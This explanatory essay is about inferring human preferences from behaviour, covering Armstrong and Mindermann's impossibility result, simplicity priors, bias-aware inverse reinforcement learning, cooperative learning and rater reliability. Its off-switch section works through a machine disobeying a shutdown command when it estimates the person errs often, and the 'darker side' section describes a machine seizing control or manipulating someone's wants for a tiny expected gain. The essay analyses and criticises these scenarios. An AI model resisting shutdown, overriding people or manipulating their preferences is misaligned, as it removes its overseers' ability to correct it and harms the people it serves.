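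Armstrong rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments that nobody has performed, and he considers this equivalent to finding a person's policy. Dividing the policy into wants and errors is a further task. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their work, but an observer of people would still have to decide what counts as an error. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong likewise writes that people ascribe preferences in this sense to work out what someone wants and satisfy it, not to predict what the person will do.

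Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and would still need to separate laws from conditions even if they knew every event in history. Another participant noted, in Armstrong's favour, that physicists see the same laws at work on many different starting conditions, whereas an observer only ever sees a person's planner applied to one reward function. A physicist can therefore start two experiments differently and reject the law that everything simply happens as it does.

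Armstrong compared the shortest programs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture plus a second, complicated one must be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the first largely determines the second. Her behaviour is the first picture and her list of lapses is the second, so the reasonable pair should be longer than the policy alone.

Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for her behaviour already computes it from her real planner and reward function, the program contains everything needed to list her lapses, and the second picture needs almost no extra code. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get from the behaviour to the lapses, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. That evidence is rather weak, because nobody has had the shortest program for a human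 being's behaviour to examine.

### How much a minus sign costs

Even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the observer must still choose between the reasonable pair and its negation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity will not generally distinguish the two, because they are comparably complex. But a small difference in complexity can be enough. If the negation is ten bits longer, a prior that halves with each bit makes the reasonable pair 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A machine with these odds would value each action at 99.8 per cent of its reward under the reasonable pair, and would make the same choices as if it were certain of that pair. With equal odds, the two reward functions would cancel out and the machine would have no reason to prefer any action.

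Proposition 8 limits the size of the difference but not its direction. Whether minus signs make a program longer depends on how the language represents rewards. Some engineers write planners that minimize total cost. In a language that makes this easy, the shorter program may be the one that picks the lowest number, and an observer who takes those numbers for rewards will conclude that the person wants whatever she avoids. If the wrong pair were ten bits shorter, it would be about 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and observing more of her behaviour would never reveal the error.

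Kokotajlo thought that the point about negation would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, because anyone can add a change to a theory and then a second change that cancels the first. Armstrong replied that the razor does work in other fields, so the comparison only shows how unusual the problem of inferring preferences is. A physicist can usually ignore changes that cancel, since the predictions stay the same, but they matter for a machine built to give someone what she wants, because it acts on the reward function alone.

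### Counting running time as well

A short program can take a very long time to run, and human brains have to act quickly, so some researchers prefer a speed prior, which favours programs that are both short and fast. If the prior counts only the logarithm of the running time, it adds only a small penalty for the greedy pair's extra running time. The greedy pair runs the ten-million-bit program once for every available action to find the one with the highest reward. With ten actions, that takes about ten times as long, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

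Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that counting the running time in full does not rule out the degenerate pairs. The planner that ignores rewards runs the program only once. The greedy planner can do the same if it is allowed to read the reward function's code, because it can detect that the code only checks for her usual action and then take that action directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not help, since each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that uses the zero reward in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

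Kokotajlo accepted that degenerate pairs still incur little penalty under a speed prior, but thought that the reasonable pair might incur the least. He considered a speed prior more suitable for a finite mind, partly because, under an ordinary simplicity prior, a simple universe might contain beings who simulate ours and write down his entire policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short description of his behaviour, and it would contain nothing resembling his planner or his wants.

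He also doubted that the simplest account of a human mind would divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It might have many parts, and people would have to debate which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on. In his talk, Armstrong made a similar point using a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences together determine its actions. If the labels were erased, an observer could swap knowledge and preferences without changing the diagram.

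On the other hand, Kokotajlo thought that people sometimes use simplicity to judge one another. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives ineffectively, and makes sure others notice. One could explain each fact separately and still believe him, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants to convince others, and himself, that he cares. Many people would draw that conclusion. Kokotajlo did not regard the case as proof, and he still suspected that simplicity alone is not enough.

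### Proof and conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in a reasonable language, no compatible pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones, and that a pair and its negation differ in complexity by at most a small constant. They also sketched a proof that the degenerate pairs remain simple under a speed prior. It is still a conjecture that the reasonable pair is markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. Nobody has proved the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis either, and Kokotajlo himself does not believe it.

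## Whether modest assumptions about human error are enough

Simplicity alone may not reveal what a person wants, but programmers can also make assumptions about how people err, and useful systems already rely on such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Methods of this kind assume that people choose rationally apart from some random variation, which is reasonable for someone driving home.

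*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. A model that treats every lapse as random noise may predict the next cigarette very well and still get the smoker's values wrong. So it matters how much an observer has to assume about human error, and what happens if the assumption is false.

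### Describing the errors in advance

Evans and his co-authors built specific human weaknesses into the inference. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more gently as the delay grows. If a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + d, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But if she is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the $100 is worth $3.23 today and the $110 is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

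Their simulated walkers, who have this weakness, move through a small grid of streets with restaurants. A "naive" walker, like the one who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the doughnut shop, doesn't foresee the change of mind. A "sophisticated" walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The inference program is given only the route. It calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise are. The naive walker's route implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she would not have headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut. If she takes the longer route and the noodle shop is closed, there is another possible explanation, which is that she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

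In another test, a walker chooses doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This narrowly reverses the conclusion, but the figure depends on how much noise the program's prior assumes.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain the two routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the program's conclusions if people are good judges of such cases, which Evans and his co-authors explicitly assume.

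In an early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann counted six planners in the work of Evans and colleagues and were not surprised that the inference succeeded with so few. The restaurant model contains no walker who wants the opposite of what she does, and none who follows a fixed script whatever she wants. Evans and colleagues had excluded these degenerate explanations before giving the program any routes. That is not much of an objection to the method, since almost anybody would accept the exclusions. The harder problem is that the program can't identify a kind of mistake that none of its six planners represents. If a walker goes into the doughnut shop because she is too shy to refuse a friend, the program will attribute her visit to temptation, taste or noise.

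### Learning the errors from examples

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which took a reward function and produced a particular demonstrator's behaviour, including its mistakes. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence.

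The network still couldn't separate the demonstrator's preferences from its mistakes without extra information or assumptions. In one version, the researchers gave it some tasks for which they knew the demonstrator's reward function. The network could learn the bias from those tasks and then infer the reward function in others, provided the demonstrator erred in the same way throughout. In the other version, it had no known rewards, so the researchers started it as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

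Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less exactly than a conventional algorithm, and this inexactness worsened the estimates more than learning the planner improved them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning from data and using what is known about human biases.

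Better networks might plan more exactly, but they would still need the two starting points. Learning a real person's biases from tasks with known rewards requires someone to say first what that person wants in those tasks. Starting from a nearly optimal planner assumes that the person mostly gets what she wants. Both assumptions are modest, but either could be wrong for someone with a long-standing addiction.

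### Letting the person and the machine interact

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) can give the machine better evidence, because the person can teach it, and it can try something and see how she reacts. But the impossibility theorem holds even for an observer who already knows all her reactions, so interaction can reveal her policy faster but can't separate what she wants from her errors.

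CIRL also needs an assumption about how people teach. If the machine is built to assume that a pilot exaggerates turns to teach it, but the pilot is merely clumsy, it will interpret the clumsy turns as deliberate instruction.

The assumption about human error matters most when a person tries to switch the machine off. Suppose a machine assigns an 80 per cent chance to its plan being good, worth 1 to her, and a 20 per cent chance to its being bad, worth −1. Being off is worth 0. She switches the machine off whenever she judges the plan to be bad. If her judgement is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her command lowers the chance that the plan is good to 31 per cent, and the machine should obey. If she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still 63 per cent, and carrying on has the higher expected value by the machine's estimate. Obeying has the higher expected value only when her error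 rate is below 20 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues record a disagreement about cases in which a machine disobeys a person. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) considered the disobedience desirable, because a machine that blindly obeys an irrational person will serve her less well. Ryan Carey (2018) saw it as a flaw, because programmers can make mistakes too, and a mistake in the machine's reward function may remove its reason to obey just when people need to switch it off.

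Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic. Milli's argument is convincing if the machine has the person's error rate right, while Carey is concerned about what happens if the programmers got something wrong. The machine cannot learn that error rate from behaviour alone, which is a strong practical reason to want a switch that works even if its model of the person is wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann described what they called the darker side of Milli's argument. If a machine should disobey an irrational person for her own good, it should also take control away from her. In the doughnut example, the person who values her health gets −0.3 if the machine leaves her alone and 0.3 if it makes her walk on. The calculation favours control whenever she is less than perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the formal model does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination,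 so the calculation gives no weight to her interest in making her own decisions.

Even a perfectly rational person would not be entirely safe. Suppose she gets a value of 0.6 when left alone. The machine could manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide, which would be worth 1 by her new wants and 0.599 by her old ones. If the machine assigns a 1 per cent probability to the new wants being genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.599, or about 0.603. This is slightly more than 0.6 because the machine assigns 99 per cent probability, rather than 100, to the correct view that the new wants are not genuine.

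### Asking people what they want

The AGI Safety Literature Review suggests that learning from stated preferences needs weaker assumptions. But the impossibility theorem also applies to statements, because a person's policy includes how she would answer any question.

Learning from comparisons usually also assumes noisy rationality, applied to people's judgments instead of their actions. Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards. With a difference of 0, the rater picks either answer half the time. With a difference of 1, the rater picks the one with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time. The assumption may be more accurate for judgments than for actions, but that is a claim about people and needs evidence.

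*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they state. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI-written answers and then justified their choices. In 200 trials, four per person, the study secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

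Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was wrong. The participant may have forgotten a real preference, or may have had hardly any preference until asked for reasons. But a developer who collected only the justification would have recorded support for the answer the participant didn't choose. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

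Wu then trained reward models, which predict human ratings, on data with some of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the strength of the learned signal in a small model, while a larger one required 32.6 per cent. These figures measure how much error the models tolerate, not how often real raters err. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when they were the closest calls, but left it largely intact when they were the clearest cases.

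This suggests that the review's claim holds for some questions and not others. People can reliably say that falling off a cliff is bad. They are much less reliable when comparing two similar paragraphs, and the reward model depends heavily on such close comparisons. Accuracy, the usual check, may also miss the problem, since the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

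### Whether speech can settle the matter

One reader of Armstrong and Mindermann's work objected that the evidence includes people saying things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now". An explanation of a person should fit both these remarks and her other behaviour. The degenerate explanations seem not to, since someone who wants nothing would be unlikely to insist that she wants something.

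Armstrong replied that an observer first has to decide whether such a remark is true, as he also says about expressions of regret. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), he compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which a sensible listener would not take at face value. The reply is correct, but it requires only a mild assumption. Most people would accept that what someone says about her own wants is usually some evidence about them.

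Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed a way to infer more from such assumptions. People often approve of things they fail to do, and they give more weight to the present when they act than when they say what they want. Suppose the woman who eats doughnuts approves when a machine steers her past the shop. If her wants are the same when she acts and when she approves, the difference must come from errors in her actions or her approval. A machine that compared the two might need far fewer labelled examples of bias, though Martin accepted that it would still need some. The comparison can't show which of them is mistaken, and she may approve of being steered because she wants to look sensible.

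### What has to be assumed for a guarantee

Several mathematical results establish exactly what an observer can infer under given assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, studies an agent that is still learning. If the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero, the observer can find its preferred action by guessing that whatever the agent did last is best. The total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the agent's own.

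The other options stay unranked because an agent that always chooses the doughnut may value only doughnuts, or may be indifferent between all the options. In both cases it loses nothing by its choice, so it meets the assumption. No method can tell these cases apart, so the observer's error in at least one of them never shrinks, however long the observer watches. A machine relying on these observations would have trouble choosing the next best option if doughnuts were unavailable.

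If the agent is noisily rational, how often it makes its second choice provides the missing information about its rewards. For example, if it goes in nine times out of ten, the difference in reward between going in and walking on is ln(0.9/0.1)/β, or about 2.2/β, where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option.

The observer has to know β to use the formula. If β is 1, the difference is 2.2, and if β is 10, it is 0.22. The model also requires β to be at least zero. If β were −1, the difference would be −2.2, and the agent would usually pick what she likes least. This requirement rules out the double negation, which no amount of observed behaviour could exclude. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that real people do not fit the model well, since a perfectly noisily rational agent would have to estimate the value of every option exactly.

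Laidlaw and Russell found in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that people's uncertainty can also help the observer. They study someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor who treats patients with at least a 20 per cent chance of an illness, and no others, must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor would treat the sick and nobody else, and an observer would learn nothing about how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

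Laidlaw and Russell give conditions under which the observer can infer the exact trade-off even if the person does not decide optimally. These conditions must limit how the person errs. For example, a doctor who misjudges every 20 per cent chance as 50 per cent and considers the two mistakes equally bad could treat the same patients as a doctor who judges the chances correctly but considers one mistake worse than the other.

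Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume less about the form of people's errors. Their observer watches several imperfect people who share a reward function, and is given an upper limit on how much value each person loses through mistakes. The observer discards every reward function under which anyone's loss would exceed their limit, so each new person can only shrink the set. If the demonstrations are varied enough, the set can shrink to the reward functions under which the behaviour that is optimal for the shared reward function is also optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly that well.

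The limits have to be right. The woman who values her health loses 0.6 by eating the doughnut, the difference between 0.3 and −0.3. If the observer sets her limit at 0.5, it will discard her true reward function, and further data cannot bring it back. A limit of 2 is safe, because with rewards between −1 and 1 nobody can lose more than that in a single choice, but for the same reason it doesn't let the observer discard any reward function. A limit below 2 is useful only if someone knows roughly how badly she errs, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

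A reward function that gives every action the same reward also satisfies any limit on human error, because no choice can be worse than another. Kim and colleagues therefore need additional rules to avoid choosing it. They also construct cases in which their more cautious method comes arbitrarily close to the right set, while two standard methods, one based on noisy rationality and the other on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error.

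Even assuming that someone makes no mistakes is not always enough to predict what she will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects it has learned perfectly, and an observer knows what it is trying to maximise. The patients then start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different beliefs the AI might hold about how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the observer has seen, and they lead to opposite choices. Depending on what the AI believes, its estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. To predict its choice, the observer would need to assume something about the AI's beliefs as well as its errors.

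### How far a few examples would go

People might not have to write all these assumptions down. In the more hopeful of Armstrong's two scenarios, they label a few examples, such as that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never seen before. These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia as information about what humans want, rather than only as more behaviour to predict, and each thing it learns helps it interpret the next.

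In the pessimistic scenario, the labelled examples do not generalise. Armstrong thinks anchoring may be more like a taste than like other biases, such as hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. If preferences and biases do not fall into two natural groups, a machine could sort every labelled example correctly and still confuse the two elsewhere. Reading more would not necessarily help, because authors write for readers who already know what a preference is. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help either, just as it would not help an image classifier whose training labels were wrong. People could correct the mistakes they noticed, but the machine might keep making others where nobody had supplied a label.
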